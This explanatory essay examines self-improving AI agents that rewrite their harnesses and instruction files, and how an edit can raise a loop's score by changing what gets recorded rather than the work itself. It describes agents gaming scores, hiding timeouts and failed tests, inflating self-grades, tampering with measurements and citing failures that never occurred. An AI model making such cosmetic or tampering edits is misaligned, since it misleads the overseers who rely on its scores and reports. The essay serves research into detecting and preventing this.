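# Self-improving AI agents that edit their instructions to look better without getting better

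## What does an agent change when it edits its own instructions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and search the web. It works through dozens of steps until it declares a task finished. People who build agents spend much of their time adjusting the software and written instructions around the model, and researchers have begun to give that job to the agents themselves. The agent reads records of its past work, rewrites part of its instructions or software, and keeps the rewrite if a score goes up. Sometimes the score goes up because the agent now does its work better. It can also go up because the rewrite altered the records or tests that the score is based on, while the work stayed the same or got worse. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the score alone.

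### The harness and the instruction file

Everything around an agent's model is usually called the harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the prompts, tools, memory, checking rules, permissions and control software between a model and its environment. A model on its own only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into a command, runs it, feeds the output back, trims the history when it grows too long, and determines when to stop. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides this work among four components, which handle context and memory, the sequence of steps, the actions, and the checks before the agent stops. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so editing the harness can improve an agent's performance.

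One part an agent can change is its instruction file, a text file that it reads at the start of a task. A common format for coding agents is AGENTS.md, which over 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its official page. The file is ordinary text with no required fields. Developers typically fill it with set-up commands, test commands and style rules, and an agent will try to run the listed tests and fix any failures before it finishes.

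Here is an invented one, for a company's billing software:

```
Notes for agents working on billing
- Run `make test` before you finish.
- All amounts are whole cents. Never store euros as decimals.
- If the tax server times out, try again once.
```

Suppose someone asks the agent to take 15% off an item that costs €9.99. The harness puts these lines into the model's input along with the request. Without the line about cents, the model may well store the new price as 8.4915, which later causes a rounding error in the accounts. With the line, it will more likely store the price in cents, as 849. The model itself hasn't changed, but it produces different code because its input is different. The line doesn't guarantee the right result, because the model can ignore an instruction, though it can't ignore a program that blocks the action.

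Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how much instruction files change what coding agents do. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may arise because projects whose files mention uv probably rely on it. Still, the agents generally did what the files asked. They did not clearly solve more tasks as a result, and the files raised the cost of a run by over 20% on average.

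### One turn of the loop

A self-improvement loop automates the editing. A person or a program proposes an edit, the agent runs with it, and the loop scores the run and keeps or discards the edit. Proposed edits draw on the trace, which is the record of a run and includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and the final report. *Self-Harness* is a useful example because it describes each step of its loop.

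The model first works through a batch of tasks under the current harness, and a fixed evaluator marks each run as a pass or a fail. The system then groups the failed traces. Two failures go in the same group only if they match on what the evaluator rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general habit behind that behaviour. Two runs that timed out for different reasons therefore go in separate groups, since they probably need different repairs.

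The same model then acts as the editor. It receives the failure groups, a list of the parts it may change, notes on behaviour that already works, and summaries of edits tried in earlier rounds. It writes several small, distinct edits, each with a note on the failure it targets and what it might break.

One of these edits, for a model called MiniMax M2.5, changed a single instruction. The original instruction was to begin by inspecting the workspace and looking for the smallest relevant place to make a change. The new one was to identify the required output file, create a first version as early as possible, and improve it from there. In a task about counting tokens in a dataset, the run under the original harness ended without the answer file. Under the edited harness, the agent computed the count, wrote the file and read it back before stopping. Zhang and colleagues picked this pair of traces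 as an illustration, and the edited harness contained two other changes, including a message that redirects the agent after 50 tool messages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new instruction alone.

Then comes the scoring. The system runs each candidate on the tasks that supplied the failures and also on a second set, whose traces the editor never sees. Write Δ₁ for the change in the number of tasks passed on the first set and Δ₂ for the change on the second. The system accepts an edit only if

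Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is greater than 0.

The system rejects an edit that gains five tasks on the first set but loses one on the second, even though the agent completes more tasks in total. It merges compatible passing edits into the next harness, logs the rejected ones, and repeats the process. Every later run uses the merged edits, even if no one remembers why they were made.

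Pass rates rose in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks. MiniMax M2.5 went from 42.2% to 53.9% on a set of command-line tasks. GLM-5 had both the smallest overall gain, 3.5 percentage points, and the largest, 40.6. Only the traces of the second, "held-out" task set are held out. Its scores decide which edits survive, so a gain on it is weaker evidence than a gain on tasks the loop never used.

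The other steps depend on scoring. Chen (2026) removed it in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, where models repeatedly rewrote files of expert advice without trying a task, looking at a run or receiving any judgement of the result. Every model did worse with the rewritten files on every benchmark, by an average of 15 points on SkillsBench after thirty rounds. Rewriting made the files more like what the model would have written anyway, and the expert knowledge that the model lacked disappeared first. The files were in plain language, so the finding is directly relevant to instruction files.

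### How much of itself an agent may edit

The parts of a harness that an agent might rewrite include:

- instructions, the standing text that it reads at the start of a task
- skills, which are written or programmed procedures for a particular kind of job
- memory, the facts and notes saved from earlier runs
- tools, including the descriptions from which the model works out how to use them
- control code, which limits the number of steps, handles retries and breaks loops
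- tests and other checks that the agent runs before it reports that it has finished.

An agent's instructions and memory are mostly plain language, but its control code and tests are programs, and changing them can force or forbid an action outright. Many of the systems in Shah and Kathrotia's comparison edit program code, often alongside prompts.

The model's weights, the numbers set in training that store what it has learned, usually stay fixed. Editing text or code takes much less computing power than training, and a person can read the change and undo it. Fixed weights also make results easier to interpret, because any shift in the pass rate must come from the harness or from chance. The exceptions are all recent. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six US universities had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly,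 and the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The work had not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act in an environment, and again only the largest of four models, also with 27 billion weights, found an edit that held.

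Systems that leave the model's weights unchanged differ widely in what they let the agent edit. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness whose agent can create, change and delete its own prompt notes, memories, skills and specifications for helper agents. The agent cannot edit the base prompt, and the harness keeps earlier versions so that an edit can be reversed. *Self-Harness* lets the model edit only one file, which configures the harness, and only at points its designers declared in advance.

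In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its whole codebase. The agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. In one experiment, however, an edit hid a fault instead of fixing it. The agent could not change the procedure that stores its variants and picks which one to develop next.

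*Hyperagents* (2026) extends that design by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the edits into a single editable program, so the editor can rewrite itself too. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the system added a performance tracker and a persistent memory to itself without explicit instructions to do so. It could not modify the outer optimisation loop.

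None of this is runaway self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. No one has yet shown that this improvement reliably accelerates.

### Where the score comes from

A loop's visible score is the number it uses to decide which edit to keep. The builder wants good work on real tasks and uses the visible score as a proxy for it because a program can compute the score after every edit.

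Task tests, in which someone other than the agent writes a program to check the result, are the most reliable source of evidence. The benchmarks above work this way. Most everyday work has no such program, so some loops have a model read the trace and judge it. In *GUARD* (2026), a reviewer without reference answers checks each trace against simple task requirements, and the loop keeps an update only when its gains outweigh what it broke. This kind of judge relies on the trace, so an agent that writes a more convincing final report changes part of the evidence.

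An agent can also perform worse after revising its harness based only on its own reading of its runs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had three models revise their harnesses on 89 command-line tasks without seeing test results. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% of tasks solved to 69.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 69.9% to 71.4% and GPT-5.4 mini from 59.4% to 61.3%. The average over the three models fell from 68.2% to 67.4%.

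Errors in logs are simpler to count. jedi.be's *Self-Tuning Context* describes a developer who runs an agent on a 20-year-old codebase, collects passes and failures, running times and full error logs, and lets an optimiser propose a sharper skill file. A loop built on such data could score an edit by the number of errors logged afterwards. Users can also supply the signal through ratings or corrections. In *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn*, Jozefiak (2026) credits six months of his own corrections for his agent's progress, though that is one person's account of one agent.

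The agent's own tests are the remaining source, and they are easy to introduce. The sample file on the AGENTS.md page tells the agent to add or update tests for any code it changes, even if nobody asked. That is sound advice for ordinary programming, but if a loop then counts passing tests as its score, the agent is writing some of the tests that determine its score. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach.

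All of these scores are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, written while he was at the Bank of England, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

Suppose the loop keeps whichever edit to the billing file leaves the fewest errors in the log, and the agent adds one line under the rule about the tax server: "Log a timeout only if the second try also fails." The error count drops at the next run, so the loop keeps the line, even though the server times out as often as before and every invoice comes out the same.

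## When is an edit cosmetic rather than a real improvement?

Instead of the timeout line, the billing agent might have added an instruction to wait ten seconds before its second try. That edit could also have lowered the error count, but the reason would have been that the tax server answered more often.

An edit can reach the visible score by two routes:

```
behaviour route:  edit → behaviour → trace → score
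reporting route:  edit → reporting → trace → score
```

An edit is cosmetic when it raises the visible score by changing what the loop records or measures, with no matching gain in deployment performance. Deployment performance is how well the agent does the real work, judged by something the loop doesn't optimise. An edit can change the trace through the behaviour route, where the agent does something different, such as running a test it used to skip, or through the reporting route, where it does the same work but records it differently. Only the behaviour route can improve the work, though it can also make it worse.

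The distinction comes from research on people who adapt to algorithms that score them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response "gaming" if it changes the algorithm's prediction but not the quality that the algorithm tries to predict, and "improvement" if it changes both. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Contributing more in order to get hired is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. It is gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, because the same contributions then raise an applicant's ranking without improving their skill.

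So the definition needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Write S for the visible score and D for deployment performance, both for the same model on the same kind of task:

ΔS = S(with the edit) − S(without it)

ΔD = D(with the edit) − D(without it)

A real improvement has ΔD > 0. A purely cosmetic edit has ΔS > 0 by the reporting route and ΔD ≤ 0.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a formal version of the two routes. They consider an agent whose reward depends on an observation o, while the designer cares about the true state of the world s′. An action a is task-focused if it affects the observation only through the state it brings about:

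O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

The condition holds when, once you know how the work turned out, knowing which action the agent took doesn't help you predict the record. An instruction to leave something out of the report fails this condition, because two identical pieces of work then leave different records.

The wording of an edit is a poor guide to whether it will improve an agent's work or only make that work look better. "Paste the test output into your report" sounds like an instruction about reporting, but the easiest way to get test output is usually to run the tests. Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a small model. Their scorer sees only Z, a downstream sign of skill, while skill itself depends on an upstream feature X. The effort applicants need to shift X and Z is given by a cost function with a cross term C₁₂ for shifting both. Their best response changes their skill by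 −C₁₂, so skill rises when C₁₂ is negative, meaning that shifting both takes less effort than shifting Z alone. If inventing plausible test output takes an agent less effort than running the tests, it will tend to invent the output when told to paste it.

### One hundred tasks and two edits

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 coding tasks and solves 60. It reports running the project's tests on every task, but it ran them on only 70. A program compares each claim with the list of commands the agent executed. The visible score is the share of tasks without a false claim, here 70%.

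The loop tries two edits. Edit A adds the line "Run the tests before reporting." The agent now runs the tests in 95 tasks, catches some of its own mistakes and solves 66 tasks, though five reports still contain a false claim. Edit B adds the line "Do not mention tests." The agent works as before, but its reports no longer make any claims about tests that could be false.

| | Tasks solved | Tests run | False claims | Visible score |
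|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Edit A | 66 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Edit B | 60 | 70 | 0 | 100% |

The loop keeps edit B, although the checking program classified every trace correctly. The score was a sensible measure as long as every report made the claim, because it then equalled the share of tasks in which the agent ran the tests. Under edit B, not every report makes the claim, so the score no longer equals that share.

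One way to find out which route an edit took is to swap the parts. Take the original runs and rewrite their reports in B's style, and the score goes from 70% to 100% with no change in behaviour, so all 30 points come from reporting. Edit A left the reporting style alone, so its 25 points come from behaviour. (In practice a gap of six solved tasks in 100 could also be luck, which is a separate problem.)

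If the loop adopted both edits, the agent would solve 66 tasks and score 100%. If it adopts A first, A adds 25 points and B adds the remaining five. If it adopts B first, B adds all 30 points and A can't raise the score any further. A loop that accepts only edits that raise the score would then reject A, even though A would let the agent solve six more tasks. A cosmetic edit can therefore do harm by blocking a real improvement, even if it doesn't make the agent worse.

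A fair objection to calling B cosmetic is that it removed 30 false statements. A reader who believed the old reports was wrong about 30 tasks, and B no longer gives that reader false assurance. A third edit, C, could tell the agent, "Say plainly whether you ran the tests." If the agent complies but still solves 60 tasks and runs the tests in 70, C also scores 100%. C changes only the reporting, but it has a real benefit because the reader now knows which 30 tasks to check by hand.

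The definition can classify C only if the owner of the loop decides beforehand what counts as the work. If people rely on the reports, accurate reporting is part of deployment performance, and the owner has to measure it separately. C is then a real improvement, and B is a much smaller one. If only the finished code matters, both are cosmetic. B and C both have a visible score of 100%, so that score can't distinguish them.

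### Edits that are hard to classify

Edit C can also look bad. Suppose a model grades only the final reports and marks down any that admit something was left undone. The original reports, which all claim that the agent ran the tests, score 100%. With C, 30 reports admit an omission and the score falls to 70%. An instruction to say when an answer is uncertain can have the same effect. Such an edit is the reverse of a cosmetic one because it can make the agent more useful while making its traces look worse, and the loop discards it for that reason.

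An edit that shortens logs can be cosmetic but harmless. Suppose an edit cuts a log from 400 lines to 40 by dropping repeated progress messages, and a model that judges traces gives tidy ones higher marks. No information is lost, and the owner may well want to keep the edit because short logs are easier to read, but the higher score isn't evidence of better work. If the shorter log also leaves more room in the agent's input and the agent makes fewer mistakes as a result, that part of the gain comes from changed behaviour and should show up in D.

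Removing a faulty alarm is harder to classify. Suppose the billing software logs an error whenever an invoice total ends in zero, for no good reason. Deleting the alarm lowers the error count without changing any invoice, so the edit is strictly cosmetic by the definition, even though it makes the count more accurate. The sensible response is to keep the edit and recompute the old version's score without the alarm. Both versions then get the same score, so the edit no longer looks like an improvement in the agent's work. Recomputing the score this way would also cancel the gain from the timeout line, but the timeouts it hid had really happened. Someone therefore has to establish which alarms are faulty, and the agent is a poor judge of that because the alarms lower its score.

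Some changes improve an agent and also hide its faults. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. On summarising news articles, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy sat near 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 when an external measure supplied the reward. Mistral showed the mixture on single-digit arithmetic, where it kept a moderate accuracy of 0.75 but still inflated its grades. This experiment changed model weights, not instructions, and covered only two models and three tasks, so it shows that the mixture can occur but is little evidence of how often edits to a harness produce it. An owner who finds a mixed edit should credit it with ΔD only, and remove the part that hides faults if it can be separated from the rest.

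An edit can be worthless even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of a simple board game and asked them to propose guards against failures. Every move in the records was labeled "legal", so the correct response was to propose no guard. In 60 runs on featureless records, no model added the guard against violations of a "special rule". When some games contained a repeated square, models added it in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not occurred. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15. In these one-off proposals, the effect vanished when the prompt no longer implied that failures had occurred.

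Such a guard is clutter. It isn't an improvement, because it changed no outcome in the experiment. Nor is it strictly a cosmetic edit, because it didn't raise the score, which was the share of games without a failure and was already at its maximum. If the score instead counted the safeguards in a harness, the same guard would raise it and become a cosmetic edit, even if it was added with no intent to inflate the score.

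### How related failures differ

Reward hacking is the broadest of the neighbouring terms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Edit B alone doesn't violate that condition, since the agent solves 60 tasks before and after. Choosing B over A does violate it, because the score rises from 95% to 100% while solved tasks fall from 66 to 60. The condition is very hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, the condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant.

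*Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds two requirements. First, the proxy must be reasonable to begin with, because maximising the exact opposite of the true reward would also end badly but wouldn't be called hacking. Second, the definition needs a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low. For cosmetic edits, that threshold is the unedited agent's performance.

Most of this research concerns what an agent does during training or within a single task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates reward hacking in training from "specification gaming" in deployment, where a model exploits a flaw in how someone specified its task. An agent that hard-codes the expected output of one task starts the next task from the same instructions, whereas a cosmetic edit stays in the harness and affects every later run. Task hacking and cosmetic editing can also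 move in opposite directions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own harness, and measured reward hacking when they wrote code for graphics chips, a kind of task the loop had not used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% and then 32% for later versions. The selection score had never measured reward hacking, and the result doesn't show which rewrites were responsible for the drop.

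*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. In one of its datasets, a short program is supposed to keep a diamond in a vault, and three checks report the maximum shine in the vault, the maximum hardness, and the vault's description. In one case, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and the program has overwritten the functions that report shine and description, so all three checks pass. The paper calls this a fake positive. In a real positive, the checks pass and the diamond is there.

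Edit B leaves the instrument working but removes the claims it checks. Some edits to a harness do break the instrument. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) describe a mostly harmless code change in which two lines replace the recorded accuracy with 1.0. They class it as harness tampering, which also includes breaches that never raise a score.

Overfitting raises the score by changing the agent's behaviour. An instruction file that lists peculiarities of the loop's 100 tasks may really make the agent solve more of them, and the traces will accurately show this, but the gain shrinks or disappears on new tasks. Edit B, by contrast, would also score 100% on new tasks, because an agent that never mentions tests makes no false claims about them. Scoring the agent on new tasks can therefore expose overfitting but still miss a cosmetic edit if the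 loop uses the same faulty measure.

Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal. The word goes back to experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate electrodes in their brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an agent that rewrites its reward function, which people sometimes call wireheading, from one that corrupts the information the function receives. A hypothetical example of the second is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In the 100-task loop, the equivalent of wireheading would be an edit that writes "100%" into the score file whatever the traces contain. Edit B doesn't touch the scoring program, but Africa and Ting use the word more loosely, for any manipulation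 of the measurement process, and B arguably fits that definition.

### Should intent be part of the definition?

Some definitions of related failures include intent. *AI Deception* (2025) describes reward tampering as the "deliberate alteration" of scoring methods and other parts of oversight, and contrasts it with reward hacking, which exploits existing flaws. One practical reason to consider intent is that it affects which fix will work. If the editing model wrote B to raise the score, it will probably try another way once the owner deletes the line. If B was a clumsy attempt to shorten the reports, a better-worded line solves the problem. "Cosmetic" also sounds like an accusation, and Miller and colleagues concede that calling an adaptation gaming often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

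Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how a definition of deception that ignores intent can mislead. A system could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and deny it. The output would look deceitful, but the system wouldn't have chosen the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov accepts that purely behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but argues that they are too coarse to explain why a system did something.

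Intent is testable in principle. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. For edit B, an experimenter could tell the editing model that the score will be 100% with or without a change to the file, and see whether it still proposes the line.

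The guarantee is itself a new prompt, so an experimenter might end up measuring the effect of that prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that deception requires the system to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while it misleads someone, and advises caution with words like "deception" where no experiment has established this.

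The owner also can't rely on the model's own explanation of an edit. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues insist that edits should be judged on evidence of behaviour, because the editor's rationale can be plausible and wrong. The models in *Phantom Guardrails* justified their guards by citing violations that never happened.

The intent behind the loop's design does not distinguish edit A from edit B. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. A self-improvement loop exists to raise its score, so by this standard the gains from both edits are equally intentional. Trying to raise a score can also produce a real improvement. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a student who studies harder to pass an admission threshold and becomes a better candidate by doing so.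 Similarly, a model optimizing only for the score might have proposed edit A.

It is better to define a cosmetic edit without reference to intent. Wang, Zhang and Shao do this for harness tampering, which they categorize only by observable differences between the harness before and after a change. An owner can establish that B raised the score without changing the work, even if they don't know why a model wrote it. The reason matters later, when the owner decides whether to reword one line or stop letting that model edit the file.

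## Why would a self-improvement loop favour cleaner records over better behaviour?

Selection alone can fill a self-improvement loop with cosmetic edits, even if no edit is meant to inflate the score. The loop tries a batch of edits and keeps the one that scores highest, and that edit is more likely than the others to have an inflated score. An editing model that has learned how the score works can make the problem worse, and a better choice of score can make it much smaller.

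### Selection without intent

Suppose an edit changes the visible score by s points. Split s into g, the part that comes from a real change in the work, and c, the cosmetic part:

s = g + c

Suppose also that g and c vary independently from edit to edit, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. The editor is then as likely to harm the work as to help it, and as likely to make the records look worse as better. The loop measures only s, so we need to work out how much g to expect for a given s.

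Take an estimate of the form b × s, and choose b so that the error, g − bs, has no correlation with s. Because g and c are independent, the covariance of g with s is simply var(g). The covariance of bs with s is b × (var(g) + var(c)). The two must be equal, which fixes b. For normal variables, no correlation means independence, so the error averages zero at every value of s. Hence

E[g | s] = s × var(g) / (var(g) + var(c))

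If g has a standard deviation of 1 point and c has a standard deviation of 3, their variances are 1 and 9, so on average only a tenth of any score gain is real. The standard deviation of s is √10, or about 3.16, and the best of 20 normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning edit therefore gains about 5.9 points, of which about 0.6 is real. In roughly one batch out of four, the winning edit makes the work worse. An owner who could see g and select on it would have gained 1.9 points.

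The ratio of three to one is an assumption, though not a wild one, since a single line about reporting was worth 30 points in the 100-task example. Other ratios give these results for the best of 20 edits:

| Standard deviation of g | Standard deviation of c | Score gain of the winner | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

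The easier it is to raise the score cosmetically, the larger the visible gain and the smaller the real one, so a big reported improvement is not reassuring in itself. A wider search doesn't help much either. With 100 edits instead of 20, and the original ratio of three to one, the winning edit gains 7.9 points. The extra 80 edits add 0.2 points of real improvement and 1.8 points of cosmetic gain.

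The same formula applies when c is random measurement error. The edit that scores best in a batch still tends to be worse than its score suggests, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines this with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse", and argues that even weak optimisation of a measure makes missing the target more likely. If the owner reruns the winning edit, a gain from luck mostly disappears, but a cosmetic gain comes back every time, so the rerun doesn't reveal it.

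### Where the assumptions fail

An average of zero may be too optimistic. In Chen's experiment, models that rewrote expert advice without feedback made it worse, so for some editors the typical edit probably does harm. If the average edit lowers real quality by one point, the highest-scoring of 20 edits still raises the score by 4.9 points but lowers the quality of the work by about 0.4.

The two parts may also be correlated. An instruction such as "Paste the test output into your report" can improve both the record and the work. An edit that deletes failing tests makes the record cleaner but removes a warning that the agent needed. With the same standard deviations as before, a correlation of −1/3 between g and c reduces the expected real gain to zero, and a more negative correlation makes the loop select for worse work on average.

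The normal distribution is the most important assumption, because under it a higher score always predicts at least slightly better work, however hard the loop searches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, which here means how often c takes extreme values. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. The paper distinguishes a weak version of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm.

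The effect of harness edits on the score could easily have a long tail, because one line can raise a score to its maximum. Suppose one edit in 20 does this without affecting the work, and all other edits have no cosmetic part. The expected real gain of the winner is then 0.94 points for a batch of eight edits, 0.67 for a batch of 20, and under 0.02 for a batch of 100, because a large batch almost certainly contains a maximum-score edit, which then wins. Past a certain point, more searching makes the outcome worse for the owner. If the maximum-score edit also damages the work, for example by making the agent skip hard tasks, the expected gain becomes negative.

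### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted proxy failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four. The arithmetic above describes some of these kinds much better than others.

Regressional failure occurs because proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom are not very good. The selection model describes this kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* says it seems the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Here the correction is the formula for E[g | s], which gives the owner an unbiased estimate of the gain. But it multiplies every edit's score by one tenth, so the ranking doesn't change and the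 loop keeps the same edit. The correction changes the choice only if the owner knows that some edits are more suspect than others, and discounts a change to the reporting rules more heavily than a change to a tool.

In extremal failure, the relationship between proxy and goal holds over the usual range and breaks down beyond it. Fewer errors in the billing log usually mean that the software makes fewer errors, but a log with no errors may well mean that logging has stopped. *Embedded Agency* stresses that this breakdown comes with little or no warning. The normal model can't produce it, because in that model the expected real gain rises in a straight line with the score, however high the score goes.

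Causal failure occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. The line that hides timeouts is an example. The selection model includes the result of such an edit as a large c, but it treats c as random scatter that the loop happens to find. An edit that acts on the measure directly, by changing what the log records or writing the score file itself, can fall outside the usual scatter. The owner could carefully estimate the variance of c from a thousand past edits and still be wrong about such an edit.

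The last kind, adversarial failure, requires someone who games the proxy. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* retells the story of a bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and supply more tails. The selection model draws its edits blindly, but an editing model often reads the traces and scores of earlier edits and can work out what the scorer rewards. If that knowledge adds five points to the average c, scores rise by five points and the work is no better. This can happen without a hostile editor, since the editor only has to imitate edits that scored well before.

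### What the next round inherits

If each round drew 20 fresh edits from the same distributions, ten rounds would add about 59 points to the score and six points to the real work, although a score capped at 100% might reach its limit first. In practice, each round starts from the harness the previous round produced, so the rounds are not separate draws.

A cosmetic edit is therefore hard to remove. If an edit raised the score by 5.9 points, undoing it lowers the score by the same amount, so a loop that accepts only higher scores will reject the repair unless the same proposal gains more than 5.9 points elsewhere. This holds even if the editing model identifies the problem and proposes the right fix.

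The edit also changes the evidence for later edits. Once the billing agent logs a timeout only when the second try fails, most timeouts no longer appear in the trace, so the editor in the next round has less reason to look for their cause. Even if it proposes a fix for the first timeout, such as sending the tax server smaller requests, the error count hardly changes, because it already excluded the hidden timeouts. The cosmetic edit therefore makes a real improvement to that part of the software less likely, an effect that the model of independent draws leaves out.

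Wang, Zhang and Shao warn that inherited failures can compound, and they found in their audit that tampering often persists in the best agent's lineage.

### Judging the future by current or future values

The editor has had no goals so far, but a separate line of theory covers agents that have goals and can rewrite themselves. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an idealised agent with a utility function, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to what has happened so far. At every step, the agent can act on the world and also replace its utility function or its rule for choosing actions. It adds up utility over time and multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, which is below 1.

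The outcome depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge a plan. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. For this agent the best possible move is to install a function that returns 1 whatever happens, because its total value is then

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which no plan can exceed. The paper's example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and the command sets its utility permanently to 1. After that it has no reason to play well.

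A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and recognises that modifying itself would change how it acts later. It foresees that a future self with a constant utility would play bad chess, so it doesn't change the function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. A third kind, the "ignorant" agent, also uses its current utility function but doesn't realise that a modification will change its later actions. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.

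A similar choice arises in a self-improvement loop when an edit changes the tests. A loop that scores the new version with the new tests resembles the hedonistic agent, while one that scores every version with the old tests is closer to the realistic agent. This is only an analogy, because the theorems concern perfect optimisers that know exactly what each modification will do, and language models are nothing like that. Still, it suggests that judging an edit by the standard in force before it was made is a sensible precaution.

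That precaution has a gap, which a footnote in the paper describes. The theorem shows that the realistic agent won't change its utility function, but it doesn't rule out the agent changing the function's input. The chess agent could alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. The timeout line works the same way, because it changes the log but not the program that counts errors. Another drawback of judging by current values is that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

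### Paths from an action to the reward

Everitt and colleagues addressed both problems in their later work on reward tampering. The 2021 version of that paper represents the situation in a causal diagram, with arrows from the agent's actions to the state of the world, from there to the reward, and through any other part of the reward process that the agent can influence. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. We can therefore check whether tampering could increase the observed reward by looking for a path from an action to the reward that passes through the reward function and not just through the work.

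The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. The observed reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

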